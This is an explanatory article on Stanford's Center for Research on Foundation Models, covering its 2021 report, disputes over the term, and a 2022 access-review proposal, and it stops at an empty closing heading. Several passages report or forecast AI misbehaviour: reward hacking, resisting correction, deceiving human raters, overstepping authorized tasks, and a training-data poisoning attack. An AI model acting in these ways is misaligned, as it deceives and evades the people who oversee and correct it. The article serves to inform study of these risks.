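# Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021 to 2022: the term "foundation model" and the HELM benchmark

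## What was the center, and what did its founding report argue?

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is a Stanford University center where researchers study large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Stanford launched it on August 18, 2021, within the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), with the computer scientist Percy Liang as director. The center launched with a report of more than 200 pages, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), which introduced the term "foundation model". Over the next 15 months, the center's members proposed a board to review researchers' access to such models and built HELM, a benchmark for comparing language models.

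### Language models in 2021

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next or fill a gap. Researchers had worked on such models for decades, but by 2021 they had changed how they trained and used them.

Many earlier systems depended on labelled examples. To build a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, people first had to read and label many reviews, which limited how much a system could learn from. Self-supervision avoids this work by making the exercise out of the text itself. Google trained its model BERT to predict words removed from sentences, such as the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts". The removed word serves as the label, so almost any text can be used for training. OpenAI trained its GPT models on a similar exercise, predicting the next word from the words before it.

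Developers train a model to guess missing words because it has to learn a good deal about language to do this well. They can then adapt the model to a specific job. One way is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of that job. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The other way is prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes a description of the task into the input, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text.

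Prompting became practical with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could passably do many tasks that OpenAI had never specifically trained it to do. Researchers call its ability to work from examples in its input "in-context learning". Its performance was also erratic. For example, it added numbers much better when the user put commas in them.

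These models were already in use when the center launched. Axios reported that day, in *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), that BERT played a part in most of Google's search functions and that Facebook moderated content with a larger model its researchers had based on BERT. OpenAI and AI21 Labs had begun to let outside developers build commercial products on their models.

### How the center began

The center started with a plan to copy GPT-3. In the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode: Percy Liang* (2022), Liang told his Stanford colleague Chris Potts that he and the computer scientist Chris Ré had talked, half-whimsically, about training a GPT-3 at Stanford. Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student who became the report's lead author, continued the story in Stanford's *Podcast episode: Rishi Bommasani* (2022). The group decided to practice on GPT-2 first. Nobody expected this to be hard, but it took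 six or seven months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, seemed to train without trouble. Some training runs for the 355-million-parameter version collapsed partway, though that model is still about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. Other laboratories had their own fixes, which they had mostly left out of their papers.

While the engineers struggled, students, faculty and researchers from across the university formed an informal group in March 2021. From the outset, it included people from fields such as healthcare, law, ethics and economics. Liang spent the spring talking to them and concluded that a replica of GPT-3, however impressive, would not be the most useful thing Stanford could produce.

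Liang's reasons for starting the center were partly scientific. He had worked on translating sentences into formal logic and on tricking language systems into mistakes, and he was sceptical of large models at first. BERT impressed him because it raised scores on a wide range of tests, but he told Potts, "I would not have started a center based on BERT." GPT-3 surprised him because a model trained only to predict text could also summarize, translate, classify and hold a conversation. He also had an institutional reason. Companies were building all of these models, and people at HAI were asking what a university could add. Liang answered that a university had expertise from many disciplines and didn't need to sell anything. He did not expect Stanford ever to match OpenAI or Google in scale.

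At its launch, the center had more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). The center promised open tools for training and evaluating models, because companies had most of the resources needed to build them. Liang told Axios that the models' power was "so cool", but that they formed "a shaky foundation" for the systems others were building on them.

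A public workshop followed on August 23 and 24. The programme published by Stanford CRFM (2021) listed four sessions, on opportunities and responsibility, technology, industry and applications, and harms and society. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the opening keynote, on where the field was going and who gets to build the models. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face gave the last keynote, titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", so the organizers, Liang and Bommasani, gave a main slot to a critic. Slav Petrov of Google argued that the field needed more than scale, according to one listener's published notes, *Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models* (Schaeffer, 2021). He said larger models would not solve problems such as controlling a system or getting it to justify its decisions, because those problems do not depend on scale. Critics at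 the workshop and on Twitter also objected to the term "foundation model", and Bommasani and Liang (2021) answered them that October in *Reflections on Foundation Models*.

### The report and its definition

The report began as a set of memos. Liang asked people in each area to write one page on how the new models related to their subject, and everyone wrote more. Over the following months the memos became 26 sections in four parts: capabilities, applications, technology and society. More than 100 people took part, including economists, philosophers and members of the medical faculty. Much of the text surveys existing work. A different group signed each section, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that not every author holds every view in the report. The warning matters because some of the specialist sections are more cautious than the introduction, which contains the general thesis.

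"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" defines a foundation model as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition doesn't set a minimum size, specify how broad the data must be, or require the data to be text. The examples include the language models BERT and GPT-3, as well as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. The word "foundation" refers to the model's unfinished state. It supports other systems and needs to be adapted before it does a particular job.

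Bommasani and colleagues thought the scale of the technology was new, and so was the way people worked, though neural networks and self-supervision had both existed for decades. Before 2019, they write, self-supervised language modelling was one specialty within language research; afterwards nearly everyone in the field built on it. On this view, BERT matters more for convincing researchers that one model could serve many purposes than for what it could do.

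### Emergence and homogenization

The report's central argument rests on two concepts, emergence and homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of being built in explicitly, and "homogenization" to mean that the same few methods or models come to be used in many applications. They trace both through three periods of AI research.

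Machine learning took hold in the 1990s. Programmers let an algorithm infer how to perform a task from examples instead of spelling out the steps themselves. A single general algorithm, such as logistic regression, could be used for many applications. Experts still had to decide which features of an image or a sentence the algorithm should use, and they wrote special code to extract them.

Deep learning removed much of that work from about 2010. Researchers fed raw pixels into large neural networks, which learned useful features during training. Applications also came to share more, because one network architecture could replace the hand-made feature code of many of them, though each team still trained its own network.

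Whole abilities emerged in foundation models. For example, OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically for in-context learning and, according to the report, had not anticipated it. Teams now shared the trained model itself. By 2021 almost all of the best language systems were adapted from a handful of models, including BERT and its relatives RoBERTa, BART and T5. Researchers were also applying the same type of network, the Transformer, to images, speech, protein sequences and molecules.

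The report's concern is that developers were standardizing on components whose abilities and defects nobody could list. Standardization and poor understanding would each be easier to manage alone. Engineers who understand a standard part well can test it once and rely on it everywhere. If every company used a different poorly understood model, the damage would be more scattered.

Researchers had already measured one such defect in GPT-3, which produced violent language in more than 60% of cases when they asked it to complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", a result that Tech Brew cited in *At Stanford's “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). Suppose that one firm adapts the model to summarize news, another to answer customers and a third to screen job applicants. None of them introduced the association, and each may test the model only for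 its own purposes. If they had started from three unrelated models, any faults in their products would probably have differed, and a person whom one system treated unfairly might have been treated better by the next. A shared model may consistently and arbitrarily exclude the same people, a danger that the report's section on the ethics of scale describes in hiring, lending and similar decisions.

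An attacker can exploit the same structure. The section on security calls a foundation model a "single point of failure" and cites a targeted attack on models of CLIP's type, which researchers carried out by altering as few as two of 3 million training examples. But if a provider makes the shared model resistant to some attack, the applications built on it may inherit that resistance without extra work, much as programs benefit from a secure operating system.

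How much of a flaw survives adaptation is an empirical question, and the introduction goes further than the evidence when it describes flaws as "blindly inherited by all adapted models". In the section on fairness, by contrast, how bias in a foundation model relates to harm in an application is a topic for research, and in the section on ethics, how far shared training data leads to uniform failures is an open question. Even the introduction allows that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable with the right precautions. Most of the demonstrations in the report concern defects in the shared model, not what remains of them in a finished product. In 2021 the inheritance argument was a good reason to investigate, but not yet a measured result.

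### Five stages, and where a harm comes from

A foundation model may pass through several organizations before it affects anyone, which makes it hard to say who should answer for a harm. Bommasani and colleagues divide the route into five stages:

1. Data creation. People write emails, take photographs and record measurements, always for some purpose, which may have nothing to do with training an AI.
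2. Data curation. Someone selects and filters this material. Even the most permissive crawl of the web involves choices.
3. Training. Developers produce the foundation model. This is the stage that AI researchers celebrate most.
4. Adaptation. Developers turn the model into a system for a particular use, often adding rules that restrict its output, filters for toxic text or checks against reliable documents.
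5. Deployment. The system reaches its users, and only now has a direct effect on people. A gradual release can limit the damage.

Judging whether a foundation model is ethical then means judging several particular decisions. One of the report's examples is speech recognition that works badly for speakers of African American English. The fault may lie in curation, if the dataset contained too few such speakers, or in training, if the method amplified an imbalance in the data. It may also lie in adaptation, if the application developer used a narrow set of recordings. If a court uses the system to transcribe its proceedings, that deployment decision exposes these speakers to legal harm from transcription errors.

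Each diagnosis calls for a different party to act, at a different cost. Changing the original data may require the provider to repeat a very expensive training run. An application developer can add data or a filter for much less, and the court can decline to use the product. The report's section on fairness therefore separates "intrinsic biases", which researchers can measure in the foundation model, from "extrinsic harms", which people suffer through a particular application. Connecting the two requires tracing a harm back to its source, and the section concedes that no reliable technique for this existed.

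There was also no established channel for complaints. A user could complain to the company behind an app without the provider of the underlying model ever hearing of it. The report proposes labels that identify the model inside each product, along with public lists of reported problems, so that similar complaints about different products could reveal a common cause. Bommasani and colleagues admit that even tracing a problem to its source would change little unless someone had a duty to act on it.

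"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" also acknowledged that many researchers work only on training and cannot foresee what others will do with a model. It recommended measuring the model on a representative set of likely uses, an idea the center took up in HELM, and publishing the results with the model, as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics.

### AI safety and alignment

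Section 4.9 of the report, by Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx, covers large-scale dangers. They describe AI safety as dealing with accidents and hazards from advanced AI, especially those that could harm whole societies. The most extreme are global catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear war. Alignment is the narrower problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want.

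For the previous decade, safety researchers had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Their standard worry was that designers cannot express human values as a number, so a system may earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted. For example, a simulated aircraft-landing program got a perfect score by applying enormous forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. A system with a fixed goal may also have reason to resist correction, because changing its goal would make the current one harder to achieve.

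A model trained to predict text has no such reward, but Tamkin and the others argue that goal-directed behaviour might emerge anyway. People write in order to persuade, so a model that predicts their writing well may acquire a general ability to argue. A robot trained to imitate people in videos might try to punch its operator if the videos included boxing. Models may learn deception from human data in the same way. Tamkin and the others expect further trouble if developers go on to train foundation models by reinforcement learning in rich simulated worlds, where deception and strategic planning could be rewarded.

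*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes two routes to catastrophe. In the first, a model that runs weapons, power grids or a large part of the economy fails in an unfamiliar situation. This is the homogenization argument with higher stakes, because if the same model is used in several critical systems and in the backups meant to protect them, all of them could fail together. In the second, institutions use powerful models to maximize something easy to measure, such as profit or GDP, and do environmental or geopolitical damage in the process. The report discusses deception by the model itself a page earlier, but treats it only as an obstacle to control, not as another route to catastrophe.

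*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* calls for research that begins with finding out what models can do, now and in future. It gives three reasons why this is hard. People will use a general model for tasks nobody has listed; abilities change unexpectedly as models grow; and small changes of wording can make a model succeed or fail, so a failed test does not prove that a task is beyond it. The discussion of the second reason is slightly at odds with the introduction, which says nobody anticipated in-context learning, while section 4.9 says GPT-2 had shown "the barest glimpses" of it. Perhaps closer study of small models would have given some warning.

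Tamkin and the others also want ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge, such as a model that proposes new chemical reactions, and methods for closing the gap between predicting text and giving true or helpful answers. Some companies were soon trying to close that gap by fine-tuning models on human preferences. In June 2022 Liang told the CS224U Podcast that this was making models better but seemed to him "a little bit reactive", because developers correct one bad behaviour and the model produces another. Finally, in section 4.9, Tamkin and the others call for states, laboratories and businesses to coordinate on reducing the main risks, but they don't say how.

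The section on safety takes up four pages in the July 2022 revision of the report. Misuse also gets four, inequity and fairness six, the environment six and the ethics of scale nine. Page counts are a crude measure, since the sections on robustness, security and interpretability also bear on safety. But the introduction has a similar emphasis. It lists safety as one reason to reduce the risks of these models, while its survey of their social impact covers inequality, economics, the environment, disinformation, law and ethics without mentioning catastrophe. Tamkin and the others do not ask for safety to be given higher priority. They grant that the models of 2021 may have been far from posing catastrophic risks, and that these risks were more speculative than misuse or security failures. Their argument is based on the size of the possible harm and the speed at which abilities were growing,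 and they give no probabilities, dates or threshold at which a developer ought to stop.

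## Why was the name disputed, and how did the center answer?

Most of the Twitter argument about the center's report was over the term "foundation model", the computer scientist Tom Dietterich said in a discussion published by AIhub (2021). He had tweeted that if these models were foundations, they were "foundations of sand", but he still thought the report gave "a pretty good rationale" for the name.

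### How the center chose the name

The center's members wanted one term for a class of models that included BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, but they found a problem with each existing term. "Language model" left out models of images, proteins and molecules. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after the main training run, as Bommasani and Liang wrote in their October reply to critics. Bommasani and colleagues had also considered "general-purpose model", but it did not convey that these models are unfinished and need adaptation. They also wanted people outside machine learning to understand the term, which counted against the more technical options.

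Members then proposed names such as "inframodel", "polymodel", "pluripotent model" and "broadbase model". They debated for several weeks and held a tournament between the names, in which everyone at the center gave an opinion. "Foundation model" won, though it was not everyone's favourite.

Liang explained the name to Tech Brew by saying that such a model is "just the foundation, it's not the entire house". Bommasani and colleagues also liked the word's association with safety, since a bad foundation is "a recipe for disaster" and a good one is "reliable bedrock". They added that nobody yet knew which kind these models were. Much of the dispute over the name arose because most people assume a foundation is solid unless told otherwise.

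Bommasani and Liang defended their choice partly on grammar. They chose "foundation" over "foundational" because people readily speak of shaky foundations, while "foundational" suggests fundamental principles. They wrote that the noun described a model's role in other systems and did not mean that the models were the foundation of AI. The distinction is real, but it was too subtle for people to maintain. They admitted that many people found "foundational model" more natural, and in 2023 the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, attacked Stanford for introducing the term "foundational".

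### Grounding and reliability

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called large language models "castles in the air" and objected to the suggestion that they could be a template for all AI research. He accepted the method of fine-tuning a pretrained model. In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), he pointed out that his own group had helped pioneer it in 2014, when they took a network trained to classify images and fine-tuned it to find objects in pictures. Malik subscribes to the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent senses and acts in a physical world, as a baby does. A model trained only on text can use the word "cup" with no experience of seeing or lifting one. He did not think AI had to copy babies, but he doubted that researchers who neglected perception, action and commonsense physics would get beyond narrow tasks.

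Bommasani and Liang agreed that this kind of grounding matters and answered that foundation models need not learn from text alone. CLIP also uses images, and MERLOT learns from YouTube videos and their transcripts. These examples answer the objection about perception, but they do much less to answer the one about action, because neither model learns by acting. Bommasani and Liang's closest example of that was PIGLeT, which joins a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave.

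Malik's remark that language models had shown their power only in narrow settings is now out of date. By 2026 their successors were writing software, proving theorems and running errands online, though they had not learned through physical experience of the world. They still struggle with visual perception, as Malik had noted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. The exam exaggerates weaknesses because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

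Another complaint was that the models were unreliable. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2021) compared them with an operating system. A programmer can write a web browser because the underlying computer stores and retrieves files with "essentially perfect reliability". Marcus and Davis thought a foundation for AI should be as reliable at taking in facts, reasoning from them and understanding what people say.

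Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 with a short story in which you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a bad cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story: "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus and Davis presumed that words such as "thirsty" and "absentmindedly" tend to occur near mentions of death in the training text, and that GPT-3 had no understanding of what juice is. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

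Besides the misleading name, Marcus and Davis had four concerns about the report. It assumed that the models' problems would be solved, without explaining how. It ignored much of what linguists, psychologists and earlier machine learning researchers had learned. It overlooked how little the models had changed practical AI outside a few uses such as translation and web search, while specialized systems such as the Go program AlphaGo had produced many of the field's famous successes. And it encouraged other researchers to take the same narrow view.

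Bommasani and Liang conceded the point about reliability, writing that existing models were shaky foundations "in significant ways". They suggested that a foundation model could supply fast, intuitive guesses for slower, more deliberate methods to check, so older approaches to AI would still have a place. Marcus and Davis had asked why anyone would give such a grand name to something so poorly understood. The best answer is that "foundation" fairly described how much depended on a model, whatever its quality. Google, for example, already used BERT in most searches. The word was premature as a promise of quality, and Bommasani and colleagues had encouraged that reading by writing about bedrock.

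Some of the technical doubts did not last. Marcus and Davis thought foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases, so they could not convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner as Apple's assistant Siri could. Models now look up the exchange rate and do the calculation, often by writing and running a small program. In a way this supports Marcus and Davis, who had doubted that the models could do such work on their own. Their broader objection, that the models are too unreliable to build other software on, has held up better. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

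### Inevitability, earlier criticism and industry

In a tweet that Marcus and Davis quoted, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposed that AI could have no future without these models. The workshop's programme partly supports him. Stanford CRFM told participants that future AI systems would "likely rely heavily on foundation models" and posed ten questions, including who would benefit and who should be accountable for harm. None was about whether to build the models at all. The linguist Emily Bender pointed this out on Twitter, asking, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?"

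Bommasani and Liang replied that the current trajectory was "not inevitable", meaning that developers could treat the people behind their data with more respect and big technology companies could have less control. They were proposing a better way to build foundation models, so they did not answer Bender's question.

Bender also worried that exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Malik's objection was milder. He thought it sensible for Google or Facebook to invest in language models, but wanted universities to pursue a wider range of approaches, because in his forty years in AI he had seen researchers over-invest in whatever approach was current. Bommasani and Liang answered that attention to foundation models need not displace other work, and that people at the center also did unrelated or even contradictory research. That answer described only the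 center's own staff, while Bender was worried about the whole field. In 2025, *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, still argued that the race for scale pushes important applications aside. The crowding Bender feared seems to have happened, but the name probably had little to do with it, since GPT-3 and then ChatGPT gave researchers stronger reasons to work on these models.

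Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, called the renaming "an attempt at erasure". "They renamed something that already had a name", Whittaker told Tech Brew, arguing that someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the earlier criticism or learn what had happened to Timnit Gebru. Google had fired Gebru, who co-led its work on AI ethics, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru had written the paper with Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Google later forced out Mitchell as well. Stanford introduced its new name for such models eight months after Gebru's firing.

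Bommasani and Liang granted that a new term might lessen or even erase this history, but they would not call a model of images or proteins a language model. They argued that the name made the old criticisms more serious, because a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it. They were right that "large language model" was too narrow, but "base model" did not have that problem. Mitchell wrote on Twitter in June 2022 that researchers had generally and reasonably called these systems base models. The term had been on the center's list of candidates, and Bommasani and Liang gave no specific reason for not choosing it.

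The report cites the paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors in its opening paragraph, so it is hard to sustain the charge that the report itself erased their work. Whittaker was more concerned about later readers. The proposed remedy was weak for them because it relied on everyone who used the new term to supply the history. However, "large language model" stayed in everyday use, so the older criticism remained easy to find.

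In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Whittaker argued more broadly that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power controlled by a few companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to study modern AI therefore depended on those companies, she said. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what universities studied and punished some who dissented. In her workshop keynote, Mitchell raised a similar worry about working with industry, and said that a truly human-centred AI would have people as its foundation.

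Bommasani and Liang conceded that the development of these models generally failed to put people at the center, and said they did not want to put the models there instead. They also wanted wider access and less concentration of power. But they did not explain how a university center would stay independent of companies whose models it needed to study. Access was already a problem in 2021, when Marcus and Davis complained that OpenAI had refused them proper scientific access for over a year. Whittaker warned that even a plan to share computing power more widely could strengthen the companies that supplied it. The center therefore had an incentive to avoid offending these companies, though none of this shows that a company influenced its report.

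### Education

Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio criticized the report's plans for schools in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), while both worked at Microsoft Research. The report had presented adaptable models as a possible way to bring good teaching to all learners at a manageable cost. Blodgett and Madaio replied that people had made similar promises about educational radio, television and computers, and more recently about free online university courses. Supporters said the courses would reach people who could not afford university, but most of those who completed them were already well educated and lived in the Global North. The courses also spread teaching by video lecture, which research suggests is less effective than active learning.

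Blodgett and Madaio thought a shared model could spread such choices further. The report had suggested training feedback tools on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum where the advice may be poor teaching and the culture often excludes women and beginners. A model's feedback on essays may pressure students who speak minority varieties of English to write like the majority. When a model lacks what a good teacher knows about a student's life, its developers may respond by collecting more data on children.

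Blodgett and Madaio expected teachers to be involved only when developers adapt a foundation model for classrooms, after a company has chosen the data and decided what the model should learn. Developers can adapt a model to a particular classroom more easily than they can a recorded lecture, but that would not give teachers a part in the earlier decisions. Bommasani and Liang named students among the people who matter in the development of these models, but said nothing about schools or about involving teachers earlier, so the objection stood. Because its evidence came from older technologies, in 2021 it was a reason to expect harm from foundation models in classrooms, but nobody had yet measured any.

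### Steinhardt's forecast

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, liked the report but thought it was too cautious. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he agreed that emergence and homogenization were the right themes, but complained that Bommasani and colleagues had not followed them to their conclusions.

Steinhardt used "emergence" in a stricter sense than the report. He meant that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind, often abruptly, as ice melts when the temperature passes a certain point. GPT-3, for example, had become able to do arithmetic after only a thirtyfold increase in model size. Dangerous abilities could emerge the same way, and Steinhardt suggested that models might become capable of hacking before anyone had time to respond. He also expected models to deceive people. A model that plans well and understands its situation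 is better able to do this, and training on human ratings encourages it, because a model can get a good rating by misleading the rater.

Homogenization would slow the response. Steinhardt estimated that a new ability took six months to five years to go from first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often took years or decades to react. By the time they did, society might depend on models that developers could not easily rebuild. He wanted researchers to start planning a decade ahead.

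Steinhardt's complaint was a fairer criticism of the report's introduction than of its safety section, which discussed deception and unpredictable abilities. Bommasani and Liang thanked him for his commentary but did not discuss sudden dangers or deceptive models in their reply.

Later events support Steinhardt's forecast. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. Until April, no model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street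 Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. These cases do not settle whether training on human ratings causes the deception.

### The term in law

California later adopted the center's term in its law on large AI developers. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Its main duties concern "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. President Biden's executive order on foundation models, since rescinded, used the same threshold, according to DLA Piper (2025).

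The European Union's AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", a term close to one the center had considered and rejected. But its definition, as the European Commission quotes it, uses more of the center's language than California's, which keeps the name "foundation model" but leaves out self-supervision. The EU definition mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale" and covers models that companies can build into "a variety of downstream systems or applications".

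The AI Now Institute disliked the European term too. It argued in 2023 that companies were using "general purpose" to claim that models without a defined use should face different rules or none. People use the two names almost interchangeably. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, written for New Zealand businesses, notes that the models Europe regulates are sometimes called foundation models.

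A model could still meet one definition and not another. The center's definition requires that developers can adapt a model to many tasks. Europe's law also requires the model to perform many tasks competently, and California's requires it to be designed for general output. BERT, one of the center's original examples, usually needs fine-tuning before it is useful, so it might not count under either law.

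## Who should get access to the models, and who should decide?

In 2021, universities could not train the largest AI models and mostly could not inspect them. Bommasani and colleagues called this a loss of accessibility in the center's founding report. Deep learning researchers had often published their code and data. But OpenAI let only a limited group use GPT-3, through an interface it controlled, and had not released the training data even for GPT-2. Studying smaller models was a poor substitute, because abilities such as in-context learning had appeared only in large ones.

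Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to pay for shared computing power, as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. The US National Science Foundation began piloting such a scheme in January 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Public computing helps academics build their own models but does not let them inspect the models that companies sell.

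### Mistral

The center made its first practical contribution on August 26, 2021, eight days after its launch, when its engineers released Mistral, a library of code for training language models. (The French company Mistral AI, founded in 2023, is unrelated.) The engineers also released ten models they had trained for practice, five in each of two GPT-2 sizes.

Each of the five models of a given size had a different random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters. A researcher who finds a quirk in one model can check the other four to see whether it was an accident of that run. The engineers also saved 610 snapshots of each model during training so others could see when an ability or a bias first appeared. The full set took up 22 terabytes. Stanford CRFM put only a small part online at first and offered, half-jokingly, to mail the rest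 on external drives. The center's *Download Models* later listed all ten models on Hugging Face, with snapshots for each.

The engineers' struggle with crashing training runs was an argument for access. They saw in their logs that numbers in the attention calculation, which determines how much each word affects the others, were growing too large for the 16-bit format they used. Other researchers mostly suggested changing settings such as the learning rate, which didn't help. The engineers found the answer by reading code that others had published. GPT-Neo, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, relied on a library that switched to a 32-bit format for this calculation. Nvidia's Megatron-LM did the same and also scaled the numbers down in deeper layers. Mistral adopted both fixes. OpenAI, by contrast, had not stated in its GPT-3 paper what numerical precision it used.

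Mistral made it easier to study how training works, but its models were too small to show how the commercial ones would behave. The center replaced Mistral in 2023 with a new library, described in Stanford CRFM's *Levanter* (2023). Academics still needed the developers' permission for access to the largest models.

### The May 2022 proposal

By the spring of 2022, developers had very different policies on access to their models. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, a project led by Hugging Face, released their models broadly. OpenAI gave the public access only through an interface, and Microsoft offered an interface only to selected academics. Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher, but had not released the models.

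On May 17, Liang, Bommasani, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the political scientist Rob Reich argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that developers should not decide alone who gets access to their models. They did not expect everyone to agree on one policy, but they wanted a common way of deciding and proposed a review board to provide it.

They gave two reasons. The first was that a single developer could do great harm by releasing something dangerous, and even if the models of 2022 were safe enough to release, nobody knew what later ones would be able to do. The second was that developers had much to learn from each other. Without shared practices, each would have to rediscover the same harms, and the public would suffer some of them in the process. Competition already pushed companies to spend too little on responsible development.

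EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage of releasing GPT-3 when it published the paper, because the paper showed how simple the model was to build, and anyone with enough money could now make one. Even so, EleutherAI said it would not release a vastly larger model, since nobody could know what it might do. Liang and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently detailed paper could be as useful to a rich and malicious group as the model itself. But they thought papers were rarely that detailed, and pointed to the logbook of problems Meta had published from its own training run.

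### Four questions about release

Girish Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a 2021 commentary that release was not a yes-or-no decision and that there might be "a vast and underexplored design space of release options". Liang and colleagues built on this by asking what a developer should release, to whom, when and how.

They divided what a developer can release into direct and indirect assets. Direct assets let a researcher use an existing model. The most cautious option is for the developer to run experiments on the researcher's behalf, which is safe but slow, and useless for work that needs a lot of back and forth. An interface is faster, and the developer can monitor its use and revoke access. The model's weights, meaning its learned parameters, allow deeper research, such as inventing new ways to fine-tune a model. A developer loses control of the weights if it hands over a copy,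 but it can let researchers work with them on its own computers instead.

Indirect assets, such as papers, code, training data and computing power, help people understand how a developer built a model or build a new one. A researcher with these could remove some of the data, retrain the model and see what changed, which is impossible with the finished model alone. Liang and colleagues thought this kind of access, especially to computing power, was essential for fundamental improvements.

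They suggested releasing a model to trusted colleagues first, then to people who apply through a public call, and finally to everyone. Each step should depend on conditions, such as passing a safety test or allowing enough time for outsiders to study the model. The developer should then maintain the release much as companies maintain software, by accepting fault reports and telling users when the model changes.

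### How the board would work

The board was for people who apply through a public call. Suppose a doctoral student wants to find out how a large model memorizes private information from its training text. The student could extract some of it through an interface, but needs the weights to study where the model stores it. The request would go through five steps:

1. The developer publishes a call for proposals. It decides which models to offer and says which research questions it considers most important.
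2. The student decides what to ask for and submits two or three pages. They cover the purpose of the research, the access and computing power it needs, and a plan for handling any phone numbers or medical details that turn up. Results from a smaller model, perhaps one of Mistral's, would strengthen the case.
3. The board's chairs send the proposal to at least three reviewers, including the developer. One reviewer worries that the weights might leak, so the student agrees to work on the developer's computers. The chairs then recommend approval.
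4. The developer approves, rejects or defers the request. It does not have to follow the recommendation.
5. If the answer is yes, the developer gives the student access.

Liang and colleagues expected norms to grow out of many such decisions. It is easier to judge whether a particular student should get access to a particular model for a particular purpose than to write a policy that covers every model and researcher.

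### Objections to the design

The main weakness is that the developer has the final say. If it turned the student down against the board's advice, the only consequence would be that other people knew. Liang and colleagues replied that discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind. They also thought the board would achieve little without developers on it, but would not deserve the public's trust if developers dominated it. But they let the board decide how much to publish, and recommended openness unless there was a compelling reason for confidentiality, which a developer with something embarrassing to hide could usually find.

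The proposal also excluded commercial deployment, so a company could sell a model to millions of people without consulting the board, even if a student had to wait weeks for permission to examine it. Liang and colleagues deliberately limited their proposal to research access, and a narrower board would have been easier to start. However, their worry about a single reckless developer applies at least as much to products.

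No one could make a developer take part, either. Liang and colleagues hoped that companies would want advice, help from outside researchers and someone to share responsibility for difficult decisions. Those benefits would appeal most to developers who were already cautious. EleutherAI had little use for a board because it was giving its models away. A company that wanted to keep its model secret had little reason to invite requests. The most likely members were companies such as Microsoft, which already had its own call for proposals from academics.

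Liang and colleagues called their plan democratic, meaning that decisions would be made collectively through fair procedures, not that everyone would get access. The board they described was closer to an advisory committee, since its members could not overrule the developer. They admitted that the design needed experimentation and wanted to start small. Their best argument was that models were changing too fast for any fixed policy to last, so the field needed a process it could keep using.

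### GPT-4chan

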